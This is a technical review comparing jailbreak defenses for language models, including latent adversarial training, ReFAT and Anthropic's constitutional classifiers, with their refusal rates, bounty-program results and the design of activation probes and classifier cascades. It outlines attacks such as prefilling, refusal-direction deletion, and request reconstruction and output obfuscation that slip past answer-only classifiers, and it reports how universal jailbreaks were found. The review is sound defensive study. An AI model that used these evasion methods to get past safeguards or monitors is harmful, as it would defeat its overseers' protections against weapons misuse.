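The right baseline depends on what the developer would otherwise do. Meta had already given Llama-2-7B-chat refusal training, and a developer content with that model would give up 1.4 points for the added protection. A developer who had decided on another round of refusal training could add the perturbations and, on these numbers, get a model that refuses fewer harmless requests and stops more attacks. Neither difference is secure, because the figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs, with standard errors of 3.5 points for refusal training and 1.6 for the latent version.

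On Llama-3, the defense looks worse when compared with plain refusal training than with the original model. It cut the success rate of prefilling attacks by 42 points relative to the original model, but by less than 7 relative to refusal training. Its loss on MMLU is about the same against either baseline. Refusal training also did not reduce Llama-3's compliance, possibly because of the KL penalty, but the researchers changed the model and the penalty together, so their effects can't be separated.

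*MixAT* (2025) compares the two ways of preserving benign behavior on a single model, Zephyr-7B. With the KL penalty, the model complied with 93.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but at least one of the attacks worked on 97.5% of harmful requests. With interleaved fine-tuning, it complied with 38.4% of the harmless prompts, and at least one attack worked on 52.5% of harmful requests. The second model also scored 22.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The training had evidently damaged it, so the difference between the two models is not just a tradeoff between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts.

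### Testing on harder harmless prompts

Sheshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write benign requests in the style of their harmful ones and counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases. Matching the style was sensible because a model can learn to refuse requests based on their phrasing. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the R2D2 model had done this. It refused a blunt command to tell a story but agreed when the request was polite, and harmful requests showed the same pattern.

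However, a request can resemble a harmful one in style but have an unrelated subject. Undefended Llama-3 complied with every request in the GPT-4 set, which suggests that the set was easy. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the same model refused about 10% of OR-Bench prompts, and 38% after latent adversarial training.

Matching phrases is a reasonable way to count plain refusals, but not garbled answers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) argues for it over a safety classifier because the classifier will pass a refusal as safe text. In the paper's test on fine-tuned Gemma models, a safety classifier usually undercounted refusals of harmless prompts.

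This may help explain why two papers report conflicting compliance rates for the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) report that it complied with 98.0% of XSTest prompts, slightly more than the undefended model. *MixAT* reports 63.6%. Yu and colleagues used 100 of the prompts and averaged the results from three models built to classify outputs as safe or unsafe.

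| Tested by | Harmless prompts | Undefended Llama-3-8B complied | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | GPT-4 set | 100% | 99.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, released model | XSTest sample | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| *MixAT*, released model | XSTest | 98.0% | 63.6% |
| *MixAT*, retrained model | XSTest | 98.0% | 84.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, retrained model | OR-Bench | 90.0% | 61.6% |

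*MixAT* and Chen and colleagues were promoting rival methods, but their results agree more with each other than with the original claim. In *MixAT*, the released model also complied with every request in a separate set of plainly harmless requests. The defense seems to add few refusals of ordinary requests but many refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

The retrained model in *MixAT* refused fewer harmless prompts than the released one, but it was also easier to attack. At least one attack worked on 67.5% of harmful requests for the retrained model, compared with 40.0% for the released model and 90.0% for the undefended one. Training with this method therefore doesn't always produce the same balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts.

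### Does it remove the ability?

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave harmfully. They took five models with known backdoors and trained them without the triggers. Ordinary preference training mostly failed to remove the harmful behavior, but it succeeded when they added latent perturbations. This is good evidence that a perturbation can substitute for a prompt the developers have never seen.

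The evidence that latent adversarial training helps remove knowledge is weaker. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them on just two examples for up to 20 steps. Latent perturbations made the forgetting more durable, but models trained with them still recovered 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% for models trained without them.

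Yu and colleagues tested the released jailbreak defense in a related way, by deleting the direction in the model's activations most associated with refusal. This attack requires access to the weights. It succeeded 53.3% of the time on undefended Llama-3 and 45.0% of the time on the model with latent adversarial training, so the model still depended heavily on that one direction despite being trained under perturbed activations.

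### Perturbing embeddings or the refusal direction

Xhonneux and colleagues perturb only the input embeddings. Their method, CAT, makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely under attack, and adds ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. A variant, CAPO, drops the harmless data. Its loss compares how strongly the trained model and the original model prefer the refusal to the harmful answer, which discourages the trained model from drifting too far from the original.

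Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any word, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for a simplified type of model, in which training against larger embedding perturbations lowers a bound on the error that text attacks can cause.

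Xhonneux and colleagues measured over-refusal by writing 40 harmless requests in the blunt style of HarmBench and checking the answers by hand. On the small model Phi-3-Mini, CAT cut compliance with these requests from 97.5% to 65%, while CAPO cut it only to 90%. CAPO also stopped every GCG and PAIR attack on that model, but PAIR still succeeded 40% of the time against CAT, no less often than before training. Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B still complied with all 40 requests after CAT. R2D2 complied with 42.5% of them.

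They also tested whether the perturbations were responsible for the gain in robustness. Training Gemma with CAPO's loss but no perturbations hardly changed GCG's success rate, whereas the full method cut it from 70% to 17.5%. Varying the size of the perturbations and the strength of the loss produced models ranging from highly robust but useless to slightly more capable but less robust than the original.

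Yu and colleagues, who developed ReFAT, compared a model's activations on harmful requests before and after applying four kinds of jailbreak. All four moved the activations away from the refusal direction, and restoring their usual value along that direction stopped nearly all the attacks. ReFAT therefore deletes the direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it, recalculating the direction every four steps. Because ReFAT doesn't search for a perturbation, training takes about a tenth of the compute that CAT or latent adversarial training needs.

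On Llama-3, ReFAT cut the success rate of the direction-deleting attack from 53.3% to 10.4%. PAIR succeeded 11.5% of the time against ReFAT and 20.7% of the time against the latent adversarial model, but GCG succeeded more often against ReFAT (13.3%, compared with 9.1%). Compliance on XSTest rose from 97.2% to 97.6% on Llama-3 and fell from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral. These compliance figures make the method look better than it is, because its training data included 150 other XSTest prompts. Attacks still worked when they led the model to answer in another language or in slang.

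Other papers vary the training method. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), calculates the refusal direction only once, because its developers found that updating it during training was unstable. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) masks refusal-related features and adds a calibration step after training.

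### Work on newer models

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 argues that training on perturbations around a fixed set of requests leaves gaps. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models can withstand an elaborate attack yet answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. They attribute this to training that searches thoroughly around each example but includes too few kinds of example. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model to write varied prompts that fit known harmful answers, then perturbs the embeddings of those prompts. It also keeps the KL penalty that Sheshadri and colleagues used.

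Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to the adversary, which steers each request toward one fixed harmful answer. Their method trains many perturbations at once to have large and different effects. They also compare the main methods on three models, including the newer Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell in the table gives the average harmfulness score (0 to 100) over seven attacks, followed by the refusal rate on OR-Bench.

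| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 15.7 / 10.0% | 29.4 / 5.6% | 50.8 / 1.2% |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 6.6 / 38.4% | 10.2 / 21.5% | 12.7 / 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 7.2 / 29.9% | 8.9 / 16.7% | 12.1 / 3.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 6.7 / 32.3% | 9.0 / 18.1% | 11.9 / 3.9% |
| DAT | 6.3 / 27.4% | 8.7 / 15.4% | 10.9 / 3.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 4.2 / 19.5% | 4.1 / 12.5% | 5.3 / 4.2% |

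Every defense made the answers under attack much less harmful but also raised refusals. Latent adversarial training had the highest refusal rate on all three models. Chen and colleagues' method probably had some advantage on this test, since they trained it partly on other OR-Bench prompts.

If we treat the harmfulness score as a success rate, the bell-curve formula can roughly estimate how far extra strictness alone would lower it. Making undefended Llama-3 strict enough to refuse 38.4% of OR-Bench prompts would lower its score to about 2, below its score with latent adversarial training. The estimate is about 9 for Qwen, close to the measured 10.2, and about 29 for Mistral, far above the measured 12.7. By this crude measure, latent adversarial training clearly improved the tradeoff only on Mistral, which had the weakest refusals to begin with.

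One of the seven attacks disguises requests as programming tasks, and latent adversarial training barely affected it. Its score on Llama-3 fell from 22.3 to 19.2, while Chen and colleagues' method reduced it to 8.3. If perturbed activations represented every disguise, this attack should have weakened along with the others.

Training against more attacks can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *MixAT* perturbs the embeddings of persuasively reworded requests as well as plain ones. On Zephyr, this cut the share of requests on which at least one attack worked to 15.0%, but compliance on XSTest fell from 98.8% to 74.0%. On Llama-3, compliance fell to 40.0%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes latent adversarial training as a relatively general way to make models robust, but argues that training is unlikely to make them totally robust to jailbreaks.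 It cites image classifiers, which attackers with access to the weights can still fool easily after a decade of research.

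## The case for constitutional classifiers: the 2025 system

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training change the model that answers the user, while Anthropic's constitutional classifiers leave that model unchanged and add two more language models. One checks what the user types and the other checks what the chat model writes. If either classifies the text as harmful, the system blocks it. The developers can retrain the classifiers against a new attack without changing the chat model.

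The best-known results from 2025 come from different versions of the system. One version withstood thousands of hours of attacks by bounty participants but refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. Those participants never attacked the version that added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals, which was tested on a fixed set of synthetic attacks instead.

### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" lists forbidden and permitted content in ordinary language. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as evading the controls on buying them. The permitted list includes ordinary chemistry, such as school laboratory work and the chemistry of cooking, and everyday subjects unrelated to chemistry. It also includes phishing, counterfeiting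 and other crimes that don't involve chemicals. The classifier has to let these through because it is meant to catch only chemical-weapons content, so the chat model's refusal training has to deal with requests for help with those other crimes.

A language model turns the items on both lists into many sample requests and answers. The developers then translate some of the samples and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor.

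For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues added attacks written by another language model. Including every attack that drew some harmful text made the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests, so the researchers kept only the attacks that had obtained an answer to the original question. They balanced these with harmless questions about the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. They left this material out of the chemical-weapons version because the harmless questions were close enough to the forbidden categories to confuse the training.

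Adding examples from the permitted list to the training data made the classifiers over 40% more robust than using only the fixed set of harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the classifiers got better at recognizing harmless requests, which allows a stricter threshold for the same number of refusals. In the invented filter, this would be an increase in d, the distance between the two groups of scores. Dropping any one of the three groups of permitted content, including the group about crimes unrelated to chemistry, made the classifiers worse.

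The choice of starting model had a similar effect. Classifiers built from a model with no chat training did better than those built from a finished assistant, probably because an assistant has already learned a broader idea of harm. For example, it may treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, when the constitution forbids the topic only in connection with chemical weapons.

### How the two classifiers score text

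The input classifier reads the conversation inside a longer prompt that explains the task and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the conversation was harmful. Its score depends on the probability it assigns to the harmful ending. The prompt also includes an instruction to flag any attempt to teach the chat model a cipher, even if the encoded message is harmless, so some refusals of harmless requests are deliberate.

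The output classifier has to work while the chat model is still writing, since users see each word as it appears. It has an extra layer that gives every token a score between 0 and 1, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score crosses the threshold. The input classifier's method, completing a sentence, was also more accurate for judging outputs, but Sharma and colleagues chose token scores because they were simpler to use on text that arrives one token at a time.

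Training these scores is awkward because each example has only one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer. A harmful answer may begin and end with harmless sentences. If training compared every token's score with the label, it would penalize the classifier for giving those sentences low scores.

The training therefore uses the cumulative maximum, which is the highest score so far. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the token scores. The prediction that training compares with the label at token t is

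pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × (highest score so far),

where ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three quarters of the way through training. At the halfway point it is two thirds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful answer has five tokens with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.20. If the threshold is 0.8, the system stops the answer at the third token, so the low scores after it don't matter. The usual logarithmic loss on the raw scores would still be 0.92 at the fourth token and 1.61 at the fifth. With the cumulative maximum, both predictions become 0.90 and the loss at each is only 0.11.

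If the answer is harmless, the high score at the third token is a false alarm. With the raw scores, the loss for the last two tokens would be only 0.51 and 0.22, but with the cumulative maximum it is 2.30 for each. Training therefore penalizes even a single false alarm heavily, which makes sense because the user would lose the rest of a legitimate answer.

Sharma and colleagues start with the raw scores because training on the maximum from the beginning was unstable. The maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token, so early in training most tokens would contribute nothing to learning.

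An output classifier may stop a harmful answer only after the user has seen harmful information. To check how often this happens, the researchers cut off 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. Of these shortened answers, 117 (1.17%) still contained harmful information.

### Four versions

| Version | Forbidden subject | Refusals | Attacks | Result |
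|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | People, an estimated 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Improved prototype | The same | About 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic | A sample of the attacks on the prototype | Lower attack success than the prototype |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points added on Claude.ai traffic | 10,000 synthetic prompts | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
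| Public demonstration | Chemical weapons | Not reported | People, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |

### The prototype and the bounty program

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and counted 183 of them as active because they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered them all. Anthropic told them how the system was designed and, for most of the program, which of their answers had passed, so they had more help than an ordinary attacker would.

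Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs, which they calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model gives. But a universal jailbreak needs to work only on most questions in a domain, and nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten at that level of detail. Whether any of these jailbreaks counts as universal depends on how much detail an attacker needs. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions.

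They also argue that the half-detail standard was too generous to attackers. In many of the best reports, attackers had changed a question until it was nearly harmless, or had obtained very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms. The researchers read high-scoring answers and found that many did not contain enough information to carry out the harmful task. This defense is reasonable, but it also implies that the automated grader couldn't reliably distinguish dangerous answers from merely technical ones.

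The questions varied widely in difficulty. Only four reports met the half-detail standard on the hardest question, while more than 30 met it on the easiest. A different set of ten questions could therefore have produced a noticeably better or worse result.

To illustrate how little partial success may help with a long process, the researchers assumed that a non-expert has a 95% chance of completing a step with a detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Their best participant, counting all of that person's reports together, had obtained detailed answers to six questions out of ten. They therefore assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The average chance per step is then

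0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

For a process with 50 steps, the chance of completing all of them falls from about 8% with an unrestricted model to about 2 in a million. For ten steps, it falls only from 60% to 7%. The result depends heavily on the number of steps and on the assumption that an error is final. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could notice a failure and ask again.

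The bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate the researchers call impractical. The bounty program shows that classifiers can hold off skilled attackers for a long time when developers tolerate many refusals, but not how much of that resistance would survive at a refusal rate users would accept.

### Reducing refusals without losing robustness

The researchers then improved the training method and applied it to the same broad subject as the prototype. They used a longer permitted list, more varied training data and new thresholds, and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The improved version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

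The comparison used a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty program. Against a model with refusal training but no classifiers, 14% of these succeeded. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding its output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Even fewer prompts succeeded against the improved version.

The prototype let through about one in 28 of the attacks that worked on the refusal-trained model. Suppose the developers had only relaxed its thresholds until the refusal rate fell to 1.74%. By a rough estimate from the bell-curve formula, the prototype would then have let through more than half of those attacks, and the overall success rate would have been about 8%. The measured success rate with the new classifiers was below 0.5%, which suggests that they were much better than the prototype at telling attacks from harmless requests.

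However, the participants had written these prompts to get past the prototype, and nobody in the bounty program had the chance to look for the improved version's own weaknesses. The prompts were therefore a static test of the improved version, and probably an easier one.

### The chemical-weapons version

The 0.38 figure comes from a third system, which guarded a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet only against requests about chemical weapons. The synthetic attacks against it targeted ten questions and combined published jailbreaks, methods found by Anthropic's testers, and changes such as translation. The researchers removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unrestricted model. They also set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data.

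With the classifiers, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, and no single technique worked on all ten questions. The grader was stricter on the defense than the bounty program's grader, because it could count an answer as harmful if the answer covered a quarter of the expected topics.

The researchers also tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, with no examples, with 32 examples, or with instructions to reason first. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than any of these and added the fewest refusals. They also needed the least computation, adding 23.7% to the amount the chat model uses. This is good evidence for training on the constitution, because the prompted classifiers used a larger model and still did worse on both error rates.

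Sharma and colleagues chose this system's thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on refusals. Besides the limits on multi-turn WildChat conversations and OR-Bench, they capped refusals of single-turn WildChat requests at 5%.

The researchers seem to have used much the same jailbreaks to choose the thresholds and to test the system, which could make it look slightly better than it is. The effect is probably small, because they had only two numbers to adjust and thousands of attacks. The limits on refusals are a larger concern because OR-Bench covers many kinds of harm and has relatively little about chemistry. A classifier could stay well within the 5-point limit on OR-Bench while refusing a large share of difficult chemistry questions.

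### How certain is the 0.38?

The 5,000 sampled conversations came from both free and paying users. A count as small as 19 added refusals is uncertain. If we treat it as a random count, its 95% interval runs from about 11 to 30, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.23 and 0.59 percentage points.

Anthropic's announcement says the increase was not statistically significant. That can be true if we treat the two refusal rates as coming from separate samples. Suppose the model alone refused 1.5% of conversations (an invented figure) and the guarded system refused 1.88%. The confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.13 to 0.89 percentage points, which includes zero.

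The classifiers can only add refusals, so if both rates came from the same 5,000 conversations, as the description suggests, the 19 added refusals are a real increase and only its size is uncertain. Even the top of the range, 0.59 percentage points, is small compared with the fall in attack success. A few of the blocked conversations may also have been harmful, since this was a random sample of real traffic.

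### Refusals of chemistry questions

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat and two sets of exam questions to see what people with chemistry questions would experience.

| Harmless test set | Refusals or blocks by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points added |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4 points added |
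| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

On the WildChat set, the chat model itself refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the refusals that people asking about chemistry would get. The sampling error is about 1.1 points either way, so the increase is clearly larger than on ordinary traffic.

The exam results differ even more. MMLU is a general knowledge test whose chemistry questions are mostly at school and college level. GPQA's questions are graduate-level, and the classifiers blocked more than a quarter of the chemistry ones. A postgraduate chemistry student could find the system very frustrating even if a typical user never noticed it.

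The researchers attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless exam questions at the same level of robustness. If they are right, the problem should shrink as small models improve, though for now a larger classifier costs more to run.

Chemistry probably doesn't account for most of the 0.38-point rise, however. If refusals of chemistry questions on Claude.ai rose by the same 3.4 points, chemistry would have to make up about one conversation in nine to explain the whole rise, and it is probably much rarer than that. Some of the other added refusals may have come from harmless uses of codes and ciphers, which the input classifier flags on purpose.

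### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and they could see whether each answer passed an automated grader. Partway through, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get passing answers to all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

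13,960 people tried the system. Anthropic based its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one question. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, somewhat less than the estimate for the bounty program.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants (one of them a team) did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last one. The other two produced detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic decided they didn't meet its definition of universal.

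Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so their methods did not carry over from one question to the next as easily as an ideal universal jailbreak would.

In the same document, Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks made the model less useful. Across the eight questions, the answers that passed scored on average about 69% as high as answers from an unrestricted model, though on the second question they scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic concedes that much of the gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they had passed. The comparison therefore gives little idea of how good an answer a patient attacker could have obtained.

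The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Contestants had a grader to check their answers, while a criminal would have to try an answer out to learn whether it was correct. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company running a live service could watch for suspicious users and close the gaps those users found. But if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that took 50 hours to find, the next attacker may need only a few minutes.

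Anthropic has not published a refusal rate for the version in the demonstration. It says only that it aimed for a lower rate in the later production system. The demonstration and the 0.38-point result both concerned chemical weapons, but they may not have used the same classifiers and thresholds. The two contests also differed in their questions, prizes, numbers of attackers and feedback, so the demonstration doesn't show that lowering the refusal rate let the universal jailbreak through. It does remove the main reason to expect a more practical version to match the prototype's record.

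In introducing the successor system, Anthropic says "the first generation of the classifiers" cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, with one universal jailbreak found in a bounty program and a 0.38% increase in refusals. Each number is accurate, but it is easy to miss in this summary that no single version is known to have produced all three results.

### Use in production

By May 2025, Anthropic was ready to use such classifiers to protect its most capable models. Anthropic says these protections are meant to address only harms from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions.

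The production classifiers were smaller than those in the demonstration, and Anthropic warns that they might be less robust. They did well in two static tests, which used fixed sets of prompts. The first used prompts from earlier bounty testing that had obtained at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the bounty program. In the second test, it blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak techniques to biology questions.

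The system also blocked 64.6% of prompts or answers on WMDP, a test of knowledge related to hazardous subjects, and 72.3% on a test of practical virology. Anthropic presents these high figures as evidence that the classifiers cover the forbidden subject. But both tests leave out the most dangerous information, so much of what the system blocked was probably knowledge that some scientists need for legitimate work. Anthropic lets organizations apply for access without the classifiers, subject to a manual check.

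The clearest argument for separate classifiers is how quickly developers can repair them. Anthropic divided about 16,000 saved attack prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a new classifier on those variations. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The repair also increased refusals, with false alarms on GPQA's biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce them again.

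Cunningham and colleagues write that the 2025 system's added computation and its refusal rate on ordinary traffic limited its use in practice. They designed its successor to reduce both.

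## The case for constitutional classifiers: the 2026 system

Anthropic's second system differs from the first in three ways. It uses a single classifier to evaluate the chat model's answer together with the prompt. An initial check, which takes less compute, selects which exchanges go to that classifier. In the final version, this check uses the chat model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

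The 2026 system's clearest improvement is that it needs less computation. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the computation the chat model needs, and Anthropic says the new one adds roughly 1%. Resistance to jailbreaks probably improved too, but testers found so few successful attacks that it is hard to say by how much. Refusals of ordinary traffic fell much less than the advertised figures suggest.

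### Why judging answers separately left gaps

The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and the answer classifier never received the prompt. Further testing at Anthropic found two kinds of attack that exploit this division. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker spreads a harmful request through a longer prompt in pieces that look harmless, and the chat model puts them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the chat model disguises its answer, sometimes in a way that nobody could interpret without the prompt. A classifier that receives only the answer then has little information for detecting harm, however well its developers trained it.

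These disguises also make the chat model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The researchers worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

### The exchange classifier

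An exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. Then, as the chat model writes, it checks the answer in batches of tokens, with the prompt as context. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognizable once the model starts to reassemble it, and a code word is easier to detect alongside the prompt that introduced it.

The researchers found that their ordinary input classifier could already do this job, so they ran it on the whole exchange and dropped the separate output classifier. The input classifier is larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the safeguards needed about 50% more computation.

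Anthropic tested this system and its successors through bounty programs much like the 2025 one. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer again passed if it had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer, and an attack that produced passing answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

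Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a system of the 2025 type. Four of these attacks succeeded on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. One of these succeeded on every question and took 100 hours to develop.

The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the exchange classifier could not have done better simply by refusing more ordinary requests. This makes the test fairer than most comparisons of defenses.

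### A first flag that escalates

The next version puts a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. If the smaller one flags an exchange, the system passes it to the larger one instead of refusing, and the larger one either blocks it or lets it through. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation, but the user never notices it.

This matters because detectors that use little compute tend to be too inaccurate to block users directly. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes that look for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. At a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations, and the best of the language-model monitors, which use much more compute, caught 55%. They conclude that neither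 would be enough on its own if false alarms affected users. An operator can accept many more false alarms if they only trigger a second check, and the probes caught far more of these conversations at false alarm rates of 20% to 40%.

In a cascade, the second classifier never receives an attack that the first one misses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. At that threshold, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

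The cascade needed less than a fifth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from a newer second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline, which cut computation to a third even without the two-stage design. The first-stage classifier is about a third the size of the second but processes everything, so it accounted for roughly 77% of the cascade's computation. The obvious way to save more was to find a first stage that needed less.

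### Reading the chat model's activations

A linear probe needs very little extra computation because it uses activations that the chat model already computes to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3, Google's open model family. For each token, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

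Anthropic had tried the idea in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

At token t, the newer probe calculates a logit, a score that is positive when the probe considers harm more likely than not:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b.

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all the layers, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless answer, so during training the researchers average each logit with the 15 before it. In use, they replace this with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

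As with the 2025 output classifier, each training exchange has only one label. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin in the same way, an ordinary loss pushes the probe toward a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the tokens. With z̄ₜ for the smoothed logit, the weight of token t is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(z̄/τ) over all the tokens),

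and the loss for the exchange is the sum of each token's usual logarithmic loss multiplied by its weight. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest logits, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exchange has three smoothed logits of −3, −1 and 3, with weights of 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.08, compared with 1.47 for a plain average of the three losses, because the two low scores at the start hardly count. If the exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 2.99, compared with 1.14 for the plain average. The probe can thus give a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful exchange with little penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm. In the researchers' tests, the probe stopped more attacks with this loss than with the cumulative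 maximum from the 2025 system.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier bounty testing, all by participants whose attempts they had not used for training. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. That was better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as good as the second-stage one. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared.

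If the scores followed bell curves like those of the invented filter, the two groups would have to be about 5.3 standard deviations apart for the system to let through 1.4% of attacks at a 0.1% refusal rate. For the better invented filter, the distance was 3. The system's wider separation is probably due in part to WildChat conversations rarely touching on weapons.

The probe raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers on harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in one sentence and give no figure. Although the matched threshold was fair for users in general, scientists would therefore have met more refusals from the probe.

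### Combining the two scores

The final system uses the probe as its first stage. When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −4, the combined score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15. A confident classifier can thus cancel a false alarm from the probe. The probe can also push the score over the threshold when the classifier alone would have let an attack through.

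Averaging two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Two copies of the better invented filter would each let through 9% of attacks while refusing 5% of harmless requests. If they always gave the same scores, averaging would change nothing. If the random part of their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the average would let through about 8% of attacks at the same refusal rate. With a correlation of 0.5, it would let through about 3%, because when one filter's score was unusually high or low, the other's would more often be ordinary.

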